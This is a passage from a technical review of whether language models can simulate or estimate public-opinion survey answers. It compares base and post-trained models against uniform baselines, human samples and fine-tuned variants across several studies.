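The correction itself may cause some of this. For example, a model might pick A regardless of the question nine times out of ten, and otherwise say yes 80 per cent of the time. It would then answer "yes" 98 per cent of the time when yes is option A and 8 per cent when it is option B, for an average of 53. Averaging removes the A-bias but doesn't restore the 80 per cent. This could explain the results for very small models, but it explains much less of the results for larger ones. If a model picks A blindly only four times out of ten, which produces the 20-point A-bias of the earlier example, the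 corrected figure is 68 per cent. A lean of that size should have been visible if it were common.

However, normalised entropy can be "close to 1" even when some answers are modestly more likely than others. A 60–40 split, for example, has a normalised entropy of 0.97.

The researchers then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare each model's corrected answers with those of the whole US population, those of each of the 50 states, and a uniform distribution, in which every option gets an equal share. All the models were closer to the uniform distribution than to any of the human populations. Instruction-tuned models departed further from uniformity and varied more between questions, but they were generally no closer to the census. Instruction tuning clearly reduced the distance to the human answers only in models above 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were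 nearer to the census than to the uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model's answers can be closer to uniform than to the human answers and still be a much better guide to the human answers than a uniform guess. Suppose 90 per cent of people say yes and a model gives 65 per cent. The model is 15 points from an even split and 25 points from the humans, so it counts as closer to uniform, but an even split is 40 points from the humans. GPT-4 could therefore fail the test on 19 questions and beat the uniform baseline on many of them. This makes little difference for the base models, since their answers hardly departed from equal shares.

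Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had models fill in the whole questionnaire, with each prompt listing the answers the model had already given. They produced 100,000 completed forms per model (500 for GPT-4) and trained a classifier to tell these from real census records. The classifier was right more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they repeated the test with the 2016 election questions that Argyle and colleagues had given GPT-3, the classifier was right at least 99 per cent of the time.

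This result differs from the close match that Argyle and colleagues reported, but they gave GPT-3 a real person's other answers, while the models here had only their own. The repeat also left out OpenAI's models, so it did not test GPT-3. A classifier can succeed by spotting a few impossible combinations, such as a small child with a full-time job, so its success doesn't mean that every percentage in the data is wrong. But it does mean that a model's ability to complete a real person's answers is poor evidence that it can invent a respondent.

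### Why a uniform model seems to resemble some groups

Researchers often ask which part of the public a model's answers resemble most. The result is misleading when the model's answers are near-uniform. For example, a model might answer yes 50 per cent of the time on each of three yes-or-no questions. In one group, 55, 45 and 52 per cent of people say yes to these questions, and in another, 85, 10 and 80 per cent do. The model misses the first group by an average of 4 percentage points and the second by 35, so it appears to represent the first group far better. But it would be just as close to a group with the opposite majority on every question (45, 55 and 48 per cent), because the score depends only on how evenly the group is divided on each question.

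The same pattern appeared in the real data. For each model, the states with the most evenly spread answers seemed to be the best represented, both before and after the correction for order. The pattern also held for about 1,500 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with 60 US groups, and about 2,300 from international surveys, with 60 countries. Santurkar and colleagues had reported from their OpinionQA questions that base models were closest to lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. These groups have the most even answers within income, ideology and religion. Training data may still influence whom a model resembles, but a ranking of groups by closeness can't show this unless it accounts for how evenly each group's answers are spread.

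### Are these simply human response biases?

People are also sensitive to the layout of a questionnaire, so a defender of simulated respondents could argue that some order effects are realistic. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, using 2,578 pairs of original and modified questions adapted from the American Trends Panel. Nine models each answered every version 50 times.

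Some modifications are known to change human answers. People tend to agree with statements (acquiescence). They are less willing to "forbid" something than to "not allow" it. In written surveys, they favour options near the top of the list. If the middle option is removed from a scale, their answers tend to stay near the midpoint, and if a "don't know" option is added, some people switch to it from the middle. Other modifications, such as typos and swapped letters, should make no difference. The table gives the average change in percentage points for the three matched pairs from the Llama 2 family. A positive number is a change in the human direction, and an asterisk marks a change that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

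| Change to the question | 7B base | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B chat | 70B base | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to agree | 1.9 | 1.1* | −11.9 | 1.9* | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| "Forbid" for "not allow" | −60.4 | −7.1* | −55.1 | −7.3* | −42.2 | 4.0* |
| Options reversed | 24.9 | −9.8 | 45.8 | −9.3 | 5.1 | −0.5* |
| Middle option added or removed | 1.1* | 20.1 | −3.5 | 21.3 | 12.2 | 26.5 |
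| "Don't know" added | 4.3 | −1.3* | 4.1 | −0.2* | 2.4 | 1.6 |

No model matched the human pattern on all five. The 70-billion-parameter base model came closest. Its answers shifted in the same direction as people's on everything except "forbid", though typos in the "forbid" questions also shifted its answers by 6 points. The chat models responded less than the base models to most of the changes that affect people, with the middle option as the clear exception, but they often responded more to misspellings. Where misspellings affected both the base model and the chat model in a pair, the effect was larger in the chat model in 21 of 27 cases, and 68 per cent larger on average.

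The base models' large scores look more like a bias towards option A than a human response bias. The "forbid" score is the share choosing B in the original question minus the share choosing A in the modified one. In the published example, yes is A and no is B in both versions. A model that ignored the question and picked A 80 per cent of the time would score 20 − 80 = −60, almost exactly the result for the smallest base model. The 13B model's 46 points for reversed options have the right sign, but that does not make them more humanlike, because order effects in people are generally modest. Tjuatja and colleagues tested the direction of the effects and say that they did not compare magnitudes with human data. They also found that how closely a model matched the public's opinions did not predict how humanlike its response biases were.

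*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the invitations to agree for using phrases like "wouldn't you agree", whose negative form itself affects how people answer, and notes that there were only 176 such questions. A larger follow-up, summarised in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), tested models on 37,975 variations in English, German and Polish. In English the models leaned towards "no", the opposite of human acquiescence. However, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites 2025 work on the World Values Survey in which models' sensitivity to rewording did mirror human biases.

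### Newer models

All of these results come from old models. The newest models in the census study were Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, and Tjuatja and colleagues tested none newer than Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Few researchers have repeated the full correction on survey questions with newer base models, so the later evidence is indirect.

The closest test is a side experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues, who read first-token probabilities from Qwen3 base models, released in 2025, on Pew's economic questions. Error fell as the models grew to 8 billion parameters, but at 14 billion it rose to about that of a uniform guess. The researchers suggest that the largest model may be more biased toward certain answer positions.

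*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results from an exam-style knowledge test, where position effects were much weaker in larger models, and in almost all models after the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. But a capable model can answer exam questions by identifying the correct option. Opinion questions have no correct option, so even a very capable model could still choose by letter.

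Option order still has large effects on models' answers to survey questions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models favoured options later in the list, whereas older models preferred A. Didenko and colleagues conclude from their review that the size of these effects is well established but their direction varies by model. They cite a balanced test in which LLaMA-30B, a base model, chose A 35 per cent of the time and D 16 per cent, while GPT-3.5 chose C most often. A fixed correction for a preference for A would therefore make some models' answers worse, so each model's answers need to be averaged over option orders separately.

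In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) count a prediction as worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. Across 961 survey questions, the uniform baseline, which gives every option an equal share, was worth about 4 respondents. The first-token probabilities of three small open models, rescaled using constants fitted on other questions, were worth between 6 and 8.

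Recent post-trained models often have the reverse problem, in that their answers are too concentrated. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same survey question match. In three of the four small instruction-tuned models they tested, answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as among real respondents. This need not conflict with the census study, because a model that always picks option A gives the same answer every time if the order of the options is fixed, but chooses each answer equally often across all the orders.

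### Are lettered options a fair test?

Supporters of base models can reply that lettered options are a bad way to question a text predictor. In ordinary documents, a question with lettered options followed by "Answer:" usually comes from an exam, and the letter that follows marks the correct option. Examiners spread correct answers over the letters more or less at random. If a question has no correct answer, a good predictor of exam papers should therefore give each letter roughly equal probability, as the corrected base models did. On this account, their answers are sensible predictions about exam papers and don't show how the same models would continue a person's letter about taxes.

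Some evidence supports this view. Kozlowski and colleagues found GPT-3 worse at choosing from fixed options than at finishing a sentence. Ahnert and colleagues found that post-trained models simulated people slightly less accurately with indexed options than with options written out in full. Didenko and colleagues cite work in which cultural differences became stronger once models could answer without fixed options. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried eight other prompts, including an interview format and an instruction to answer as a member of a US household, and got much the same results. But those prompts still listed the options, so they tested the framing of the question more than the use of fixed options.

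Free-text answers go further, because without a list there are no letters or positions to favour. Grief-Albert and colleagues used them in their main experiment for this reason, and base models beat the uniform baseline in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 by TVD. Having the model write its answer doesn't remove the bias if the options are still listed. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of scoring models' replies to World Values Survey questions with listed options: the probability of the letter, the probability of the whole option, and text that the model generated. The results of all three shifted considerably when the researchers changed the labels or reversed their order. Most of these models were instruction-tuned, but writing out "My answer is (A)" would not stop a base model from favouring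 A either.

So the census study shows that base models' first-token answers to lettered questions, taken with the options in a single order, can't serve as measurements of opinion, and that averaging over orders may leave very little to measure. Any published comparison that relied on those answers needs redoing with another method. The study does not show that base models lack a record of human attitudes.

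Free-text answers don't remove the problem with resemblance to groups, because the problem comes from the human answers. On the 59 economic questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, a uniform guess has a TVD of 0.235 from very conservative Americans and 0.343 from very liberal ones. A simulator that guessed uniformly, with no information about either group, would therefore look conservative. To test whether a model has captured a group, a researcher has to compare its error with that of a uniform guess for the same group, and check that its answers change in the right direction when the prompt describes someone else.

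## The view that post-trained models predict survey results better

A researcher who wants to know what share of the public worries about money may only need to ask a well-informed assistant for the percentages, rather than have a model imitate a worried person. On this view, post-training helps because it teaches a model to answer directly from what it learned in pretraining. Current assistants estimate survey results better than any open base model simulates them. It is hard to tell how much of that is due to post-training, because the largest comparison used different methods for base and post-trained models.

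### Forty-five models and twenty datasets

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers from more than 130 countries. The datasets include opinion surveys from four continents, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas about runaway trains, choices between gambling machines and ratings of jokes. Every question is multiple-choice and comes with a short description of the people who answered it, such as American workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The main set has 7,167 questions answered by broad populations, and a second set has 6,343 answered by narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

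The score has the uniform baseline built in:

$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right),$$

where P is the human distribution, Q the model's and U the uniform one. A perfect prediction scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse than a uniform guess is negative. In the worried-households example, the uniform guess has a TVD of 0.20, so a model with a TVD of 0.05 would score 75 and the peaked model, with 0.50, would score −150. If people split exactly evenly, the denominator is zero and the formula breaks down. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average TVD of the uniform guess over the whole dataset, which turns out to matter later.

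The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and the best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.90. Ten models scored below zero. Averaged over both sets, the plain TVD was 0.191 for Claude, 0.283 for OLMo and 0.348 for the uniform guess.

The 25-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of post-training alone, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet has no public base version and may have learned more than OLMo in pretraining. The 45 models include 13 matched pairs, which allow a fairer comparison.

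| Pair | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.84 | −12.04 | −20.88 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.65 | −1.91 | −1.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.75 | 6.36 | −2.39 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.56 | −21.36 | −23.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.12 | −0.15 | −4.27 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.66 | 18.62 | +10.96 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.83 | 9.59 | −4.24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.92 | 20.75 | +8.83 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.53 | 18.33 | +12.80 |
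| OLMo-2-32B | 15.90 | 18.32 | +2.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.27 | 23.76 | +11.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.21 | 16.56 | +15.35 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.34 | 27.61 | +14.27 |

The base model predicts better in all five pairs below 10 billion parameters, and the post-trained model predicts better in seven of the eight pairs above that size. The average gain from post-training over the 13 pairs is only about 1.5 points, because two large losses among the small models cancel most of the gains. A likely reason for the losses is that the post-trained models had to write out percentages, which small models do badly. Bang and colleagues had the same trouble with their three smallest models, so they read token probabilities instead.

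Among larger models, post-trained versions also gain more from size than base versions. Between 14 and 72 billion parameters, the base version of Qwen2.5 improves by 1.4 points and the post-trained version by 6.9.

Across the eight models with published results on other tests, the score has a correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a hard exam covering many subjects, but only 0.48 with competition mathematics. Claude scored slightly lower with a 4,000-token thinking budget (39.46) than without one. Eight models is a small sample, but both results suggest that estimating survey answers depends mainly on general knowledge.

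The top five models do best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes, and worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. On Machiavellian attitudes, belief in conspiracies and ratings of jokes, even the best models often do worse than a uniform guess.

### Where people agree and where they disagree

Hu and colleagues grouped the questions by the normalised entropy of the human answers and calculated how much post-training changed the score in each group, using 13 pairs of base and post-trained models. The change falls almost linearly as entropy rises (r = −0.942). Post-training adds up to 40 points where people nearly all agree, makes no difference at an entropy of about 0.8, and lowers the score above that.

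For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of roughly 76 to 24. Base models do better above that level, on the more evenly divided questions that people are most likely to want a survey for. These include the question about household finances, at 0.92, and any yes-or-no question that divides people 60–40.

This pattern would appear even if the base model had no information about people, though Hu and colleagues read it as a trade-off in which post-training pushes a model towards one best answer and so away from the real spread of opinion. For example, if people split 90–10 and 50–50 on a dataset's two yes-or-no questions, a uniform guess has a TVD of 0.40 on the first and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.20. Each question's score is 100 × (1 − TVD/0.20), so a base model that always answers 50–50 scores −100 on the first and 100 on the second. If its post-trained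 version answers 80–20 and 60–40, it misses by 0.10 both times and scores 50 on each. Post-training has then added 150 points where people agree and taken away 50 where they disagree.

Most base models score above zero overall, so they contain some information, but the entropy pattern is weak evidence that they represent disagreement well. In a regression on all the questions about broad populations, the base models' TVD falls by 0.245 as human entropy goes from 0 to 1, while the post-trained models' TVD rises by 0.10. The TVD of a uniform guess on yes-or-no questions would fall by 0.50 over the same range. Showing that base models represent divided opinion would require comparing them with the uniform guess on the divided questions alone.

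The crossover is also awkward to use for choosing a model, because a researcher would need to know how divided people are before running the survey. Earlier surveys on the topic could give a rough idea.

Hu and colleagues use a mediation analysis to try to separate the effect of post-training that comes through changes in prediction entropy from the rest of its effect on the score. A first regression estimates that post-training lowers the normalised entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11, holding constant the model family, the dataset and the entropy of the human answers. In a second regression, which includes both post-training and prediction entropy, the score rises by 15.60 points per unit of entropy. Multiplying the two unrounded estimates gives a loss of 1.74 points through reduced entropy. The remaining effect of post-training is a gain of 6.46 points, so the total effect is a gain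 of 4.72 points.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the gain of 6.46 comes from following instructions and handling personas better. But this is the gain that remains after accounting for entropy, so it includes the effect of every other difference between the two kinds of model, including how the researchers got the answers.

Hu and colleagues also compared how well five of the best post-trained models predicted answers to the same questions for a whole population and for one group within it. All five did worse on the groups, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.9 points), followed by political affiliation (5.0), religious affiliation (4.8) and income (4.5). It was small for age (1.5) and gender (1.2). The researchers had picked questions on which groups differ most, so they consider these losses an upper bound. They included no base models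 in this comparison, so whether base models would do better or worse on this measure is unknown.

### One method for base models, another for assistants

Hu and colleagues measured base models' first-token probabilities after a lettered question, but asked post-trained models to estimate "what percentage of your group would choose each option". The reported gap therefore reflects differences in both the models and the tasks, and the base models got the task in which answers depend heavily on letters and option order. The base models' prompt was also written like instructions ("only answer with one of the following options"), which suits an assistant better than a text predictor.

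Hu and colleagues defend testing base models by token probabilities and post-trained models by stated percentages on the grounds that each method suits its kind of model. When they also tested post-trained models by token probabilities, every one they tried did much worse, and many scored far below zero. The defence is reasonable if the aim is to find each model's best performance, but base models come out ahead when both kinds are tested by token probabilities. The published comparison has no results for base models that state percentages, which would also be needed to separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the test method.

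Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had already shown how much the method matters. In their simplest test, they told a model the probability that a coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip, so its probability for "H" should have equaled the number in the prompt. It was often far off, but the same model came much closer when it wrote a run of 30 flips or stated the probability.

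The same thing happened with opinions. The researchers compared five post-trained models on American survey questions, international survey questions and ratings of how likely people were to read certain books. GPT-4's average TVD was 0.550 by token probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote a string of 30 answers, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. A uniform guess had 0.363, so GPT-4 did much worse or much better than a uniform guess on the same questions, depending on the method. GPT-4's best and worst results differ by 0.32, about five times the gap between the best and worst of the five models when all of them state percentages (0.065).

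These averages somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because half the prompts included the group's real percentages on five similar questions. But a string of only 30 answers adds random error, so even a perfect simulator would have a TVD of 0.115.

Much of GPT-4's error came from overconfidence. After the researchers flattened its token probabilities with a temperature setting, its TVD fell from 0.550 to 0.273, close to the result for the string of 30. The same correction lowered Llama 3 70B's TVD only slightly, from 0.495 to 0.469.

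More recent models behave in the same way. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared three post-trained models with World Values Survey results from 66 countries and regions. For all three, the percentages the models stated were closer to the human answers than their token probabilities were. The two methods were about equally close on which answer was most popular, but stated percentages better matched the spread of human answers. Average entropy was 0.77 for human answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages, and only 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities.

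Stated percentages are thus spread a little more evenly than real opinion, so they too can resemble a country's answers by accident. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia's answers were the second closest of any country's to the percentages that OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct stated. The model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly across the options.

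Liu and colleagues also found that the two methods produced different top answers on 37 per cent of questions. If a company checks the percentages an assistant states and then has it answer as individual customers, the top answer may therefore differ from the one the company checked.

### Both tasks on the same three pairs

Grief-Albert and colleagues make the comparison missing from the larger benchmark by giving both tasks to both models in each of three matched pairs. They used 59 four-option questions about the economy that the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2019. Each model simulated the general public and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes. The table shows the average error across these seven populations.

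| Model | Emulation, TVD | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, TVD | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo-3-7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
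| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

When the models emulate one person at a time, the base model does better than its post-trained version in every comparison across all three pairs. The post-trained models do worse than a uniform guess by TVD in all 21 cases. Their answers are also more repetitive. The proportion of word pairs that two answers share is 8 to 14 times as large for a post-trained model as for its base version, even though the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5 to get more variety.

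Post-trained models usually estimate survey results more accurately than their base models, with a lower TVD in 14 of the 21 comparisons. On average, post-training lowers the TVD of estimates by 0.038 for the largest pair and 0.023 for Qwen3, but raises it slightly for the smallest pair. These changes are smaller than the 0.12 to 0.20 by which post-training raises the TVD of emulation. For very conservative Americans, the base model's estimates have the lower TVD in every pair.

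Two of the three base models also beat the uniform guess at estimation, so the information about public opinion must have been in these models before post-training. Post-trained models probably owe some of their lead in the larger benchmark to being the only ones asked for percentages. It is uncertain how much, because one economics survey is a narrow basis for judging 20 datasets.

### How good are the base models' simulated answers?

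Outperforming the post-trained version is an easy standard to meet when that version does worse than a uniform guess. Base emulation beat the uniform guess by TVD in 11 of 21 comparisons. Six of those wins were for Democrats and very liberal people, and none were for Republicans or very conservative people. This is partly because the uniform guess was close to conservative opinion on these questions. But the base models' errors were also higher for Republicans (0.28 to 0.30) than for Democrats (0.24 to 0.26). Greater size did not help, as the 32-billion-parameter model had a higher TVD than the 7-billion-parameter one.

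The much better record by Wasserstein distance, 20 out of 21, suggests that many of the mistakes put answers only one step away from the right place on the scale. That might be accurate enough for judging roughly how worried people are, but not for reporting what share chose "very worried".

Some of the error comes from the procedure. Sampling noise affects the 100 written answers but not a uniform guess or a stated percentage, and the judge model sometimes sorted answers differently from a human. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They chose the same option for 81 per cent of the 146 answers that both assigned to an option. The human was a member of the research team, so this comparison checks whether the judge followed the team's intentions more than it tests the judge independently.

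Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only on estimation, was by far the most accurate. Its worst TVD was 0.174, for very conservative Americans, while the best for any base emulation was 0.222, for Protestants. So for someone who wants only the percentages, asking a leading assistant was better in every condition than simulating people with these base models. The post-trained Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, also gave more accurate estimates on average than any of the base emulations, by both measures.

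Base models do better at reproducing differences between groups. Across the 15 pairs of groups, the rank correlation between simulated and real distances ranged from 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and from 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained models. Base models typically shrank the distances to about 70 per cent of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them.

The true shrinkage may be greater than 30 per cent, because sampling noise makes simulated groups look further apart than they are. Two random samples of 80 answers from the same population differ by a TVD of about 0.10 on a question like the one about household finances. This noise is too small to explain the doubling in post-trained models. The doubling fits the idea that an assistant playing a Republican always gives the answer it treats as most Republican.

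### Current models against new polls

The most recent evidence is a December 2026 paper by Bang and colleagues, who tested sixteen models, most of which stated their predictions as percentages. On the 961 older survey questions, Claude Fable 5.2 did best and was as accurate as 23 random respondents. GPT-6 Astra was as accurate as 21, and a uniform guess as accurate as 4.4.

Suppose 60 per cent of people say yes to a question. A random sample of 23 people would typically miss that figure by about 10 percentage points, a hypothetical sample of 4.4 people by about 23 points, and a sample of 100 people by about 5 points. The best model is therefore much better than a uniform guess but much worse than a small poll.

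Published surveys may be in the models' training data. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as accurate as a sample of 345 respondents, compared with 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. Bang and colleagues therefore collected 250 questions that pollsters asked in October and early November 2026, after the models were trained. The models did better on these than on the older questions, so memorised results can't be the main explanation for their accuracy. Their predictions were as accurate as samples of 7 to 49 respondents, and Claude Fable 5.2 again did best. Most of the new polls were American or Western European, which largely explains the improvement. On the older surveys from Africa and Latin America, the best models were only as accurate as a sample of 17.

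A model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong on some questions. For Claude Fable 5.2, the worst tenth of the older questions accounts for half of the total squared error. Consulting a second model does not identify these questions, because when the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93 per cent of the time. Combining all sixteen models raised the equivalent sample size only from the best model's 23 respondents to 25.

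Showing the model real survey results improves its predictions more. On a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents without help, 38.5 after seeing the real results of three other questions from the same survey, and about 50 after seeing half the survey. For subgroups such as young voters or members of a party, its accuracy rose from the equivalent of 27 respondents to 163 when the prompt included the result for the whole population. Most of that gain comes from cancelling errors. If a model overestimates the result for the whole population by five points, it tends to overestimate the subgroup's result by about five points too, and the real overall result corrects both.

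One of their side tests suggests that post-trained models can sometimes emulate respondents. They had three models answer as sixteen separate personas and averaged the answers. With personas, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 22.0 respondents, compared with 23.2 by direct estimation. The figures were 16.0 and 20.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 7.5 and 7.0 for the small Qwen3.5-9B. These results are far better than the emulation errors in the three matched pairs would lead one to expect. The personas may have supplied variety that a single label, such as "Democrat", did not. The models were also newer than those in the matched pairs, and two were much stronger.

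Developers have not released base versions of the leading models, so nobody outside these companies can tell whether such a model would match the assistant's estimates or produce more accurate simulated people. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held et al., 2026) gives some reason to expect larger base models to do better. The study used base models because post-training tends to narrow a model's range of opinions. Among 85 small models trained on the same web text with different amounts of computing power, the negative log-likelihood of World Values Survey answers fell steadily as computing power increased. In 35 larger base models, with up to 70 billion parameters, the gains were faster for populations that appear often in English web text than for others. But a lower average negative log-likelihood doesn't guarantee accurate percentages, and the largest base models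 in the 45-model comparison did barely better than medium-sized ones.

### When percentages are enough

Percentages are enough for an editor who wants a rough poll forecast, a pollster deciding which questions need more interviews, or a statistician who needs a starting estimate to combine with a small sample. Bang and colleagues show that combining 20 real respondents with a model estimate as informative as 23 respondents is equivalent to having 43, if each gets the right weight. A leading post-trained model that states percentages is the best choice for all three uses. Simulating many individual respondents costs more and, on present evidence, improves accuracy little or not at all.

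Other projects need individual answers. A team testing an open-ended question wants to see the different ways people might misunderstand it. A simulated online forum needs members who write differently and react to each other. A study of whether people who distrust doctors also avoid vaccines needs both answers from the same person. Meister and colleagues point out that stated percentages are not enough for uses such as piloting a survey. Individual answers drawn at random from those percentages have no wording and no correlations between questions.

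A model that predicts survey percentages well may still simulate individuals poorly. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four post-trained models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer as particular people described by traits such as age, education and politics. They compared the models' accuracy with that of a table listing the most common real answer for each combination of traits. The models at best matched the table on American questions, and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate on the World Values Survey. The models also exaggerated the effect of traits. Political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the simulated answers. A marketing team using the models to find the most favourable group of customers would have picked the wrong group in 50 to 72 per cent of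 cases.

In the three matched pairs, base models were better suited to work that needs individual answers, because their replies were more varied and exaggerated groups less. But their percentages were often no more accurate than guessing an equal share for each answer, so a researcher might use them to collect possible replies but shouldn't count the replies to measure opinion. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked one question at a time and did not test correlations between answers. Bang and colleagues advise keeping full human samples for any analysis that depends on those correlations.

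Predicting individuals' answers more accurately can also make the predicted percentages for the whole group less accurate. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports this trade-off, along with a tendency for models to choose middle categories too often. On one question, the models placed between 56 and 86 per cent of people in the middle category, which 38 per cent of real respondents had chosen. The paper also cites a comparison in which people picked "not sure" 16 per cent of the time when a question offered it, while simulated respondents picked it 4 per cent of the time. A researcher who piloted a questionnaire with those simulated respondents would badly underestimate how many people are unsure.

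## The view that models should be trained on human answers

Some researchers further train language models, usually base models, on real survey results or on the choices participants made in experiments, because neither pretraining nor post-training is designed to reproduce the answers people give to questionnaires. They see elaborate prompts mostly as a way to make up for the lack of this training.

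### The human answer as the target

Unlike preference tuning, training on human answers does not mark any reply as better than another. For the question about household finances, the target is the full set of percentages (10, 20, 40 and 30), and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that set and the model's. A uniform guess costs 0.11 and a perfect prediction costs nothing. The infinite penalty for ruling out an answer that somebody chose pushes the model to cover minority opinions. Averaged over questions q and groups g, the loss is

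$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[\sum_a p_H(a\mid q,g)\,\ln\frac{p_H(a\mid q,g)}{p_\theta(a\mid q,g)}\right],$$

where p_H(a | q, g) is the share of the group that gave answer a and p_θ is the model's probability for it.

If the data are individual choices, developers can keep the ordinary pretraining penalty, −ln p, and apply it only to the tokens that record what a participant chose. This also trains the model to match the human distribution, but individual records let it also use what the same person did earlier.

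### Training on opinion polls

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SubPOP for the largest test on American opinion, *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. Its training set has 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups such as Southerners, Republicans and people without a high-school diploma. Each prompt names one group and asks one lettered question, and the loss is computed from the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

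They tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions (the OpinionQA set) and on 133 from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers. These values appear to be divided by the length of the answer scale, so they are smaller than the distances in earlier sections.

| Model | Pew, before | Pew, after | GSS, before | GSS, after |
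|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B, base | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |
| Second sample of real people | 0.031 | – | 0.033 | – |

Before the training, the smallest base model was hardly better than a uniform guess, which agrees with the census study. Its chat version was far worse, because it put most of its probability on a single letter such as A. After the training, the two performed almost equally well on Pew questions, but the chat version was still clearly worse on the GSS. One matched pair is weak evidence, but it suggests that a base model is the better starting point when the new survey differs from the training data.

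The 7-billion-parameter model was also more accurate than a model ten times its size that had not been trained on human answers. Training it on only the most popular answer to each question barely helped (0.163 on the Pew questions), so the improvement depends on training it on how people's answers vary. The best trained model is still about three times as far from the human answers as a second sample of people would be.

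Some of the gain could come from learning habits that all Pew respondents share, such as rarely refusing to answer. To check whether the models had also learned how groups differ, Suh and colleagues compared each education group's real answers with the model's predictions for every other education group. Real people's answers differ more when their levels of schooling are further apart. The trained Llama-2-7B reproduced this pattern, including for four education levels missing from its training data, while the base model did not. The training data also had no age groups. For those groups, training still closed 45 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's error and that of a second human sample, about the same as for the groups the model had seen.

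*AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained three small open models on more than 400,000 survey records and 44,000 interview dialogues, then on specific tasks. The trained models correctly identified whether an individual's attitude was positive, neutral or negative 55 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4o with a few examples in its prompt. But the training did little to improve predictions of group percentages. The Wasserstein distances between predicted and actual percentages, where lower is better, were 0.302, 0.447 and 0.372 for the untrained models with a few examples in the prompt, and 0.297, 0.458 and 0.385 for the trained versions. That test had only 36 cases, so these differences don't mean much.

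### New topics and later years

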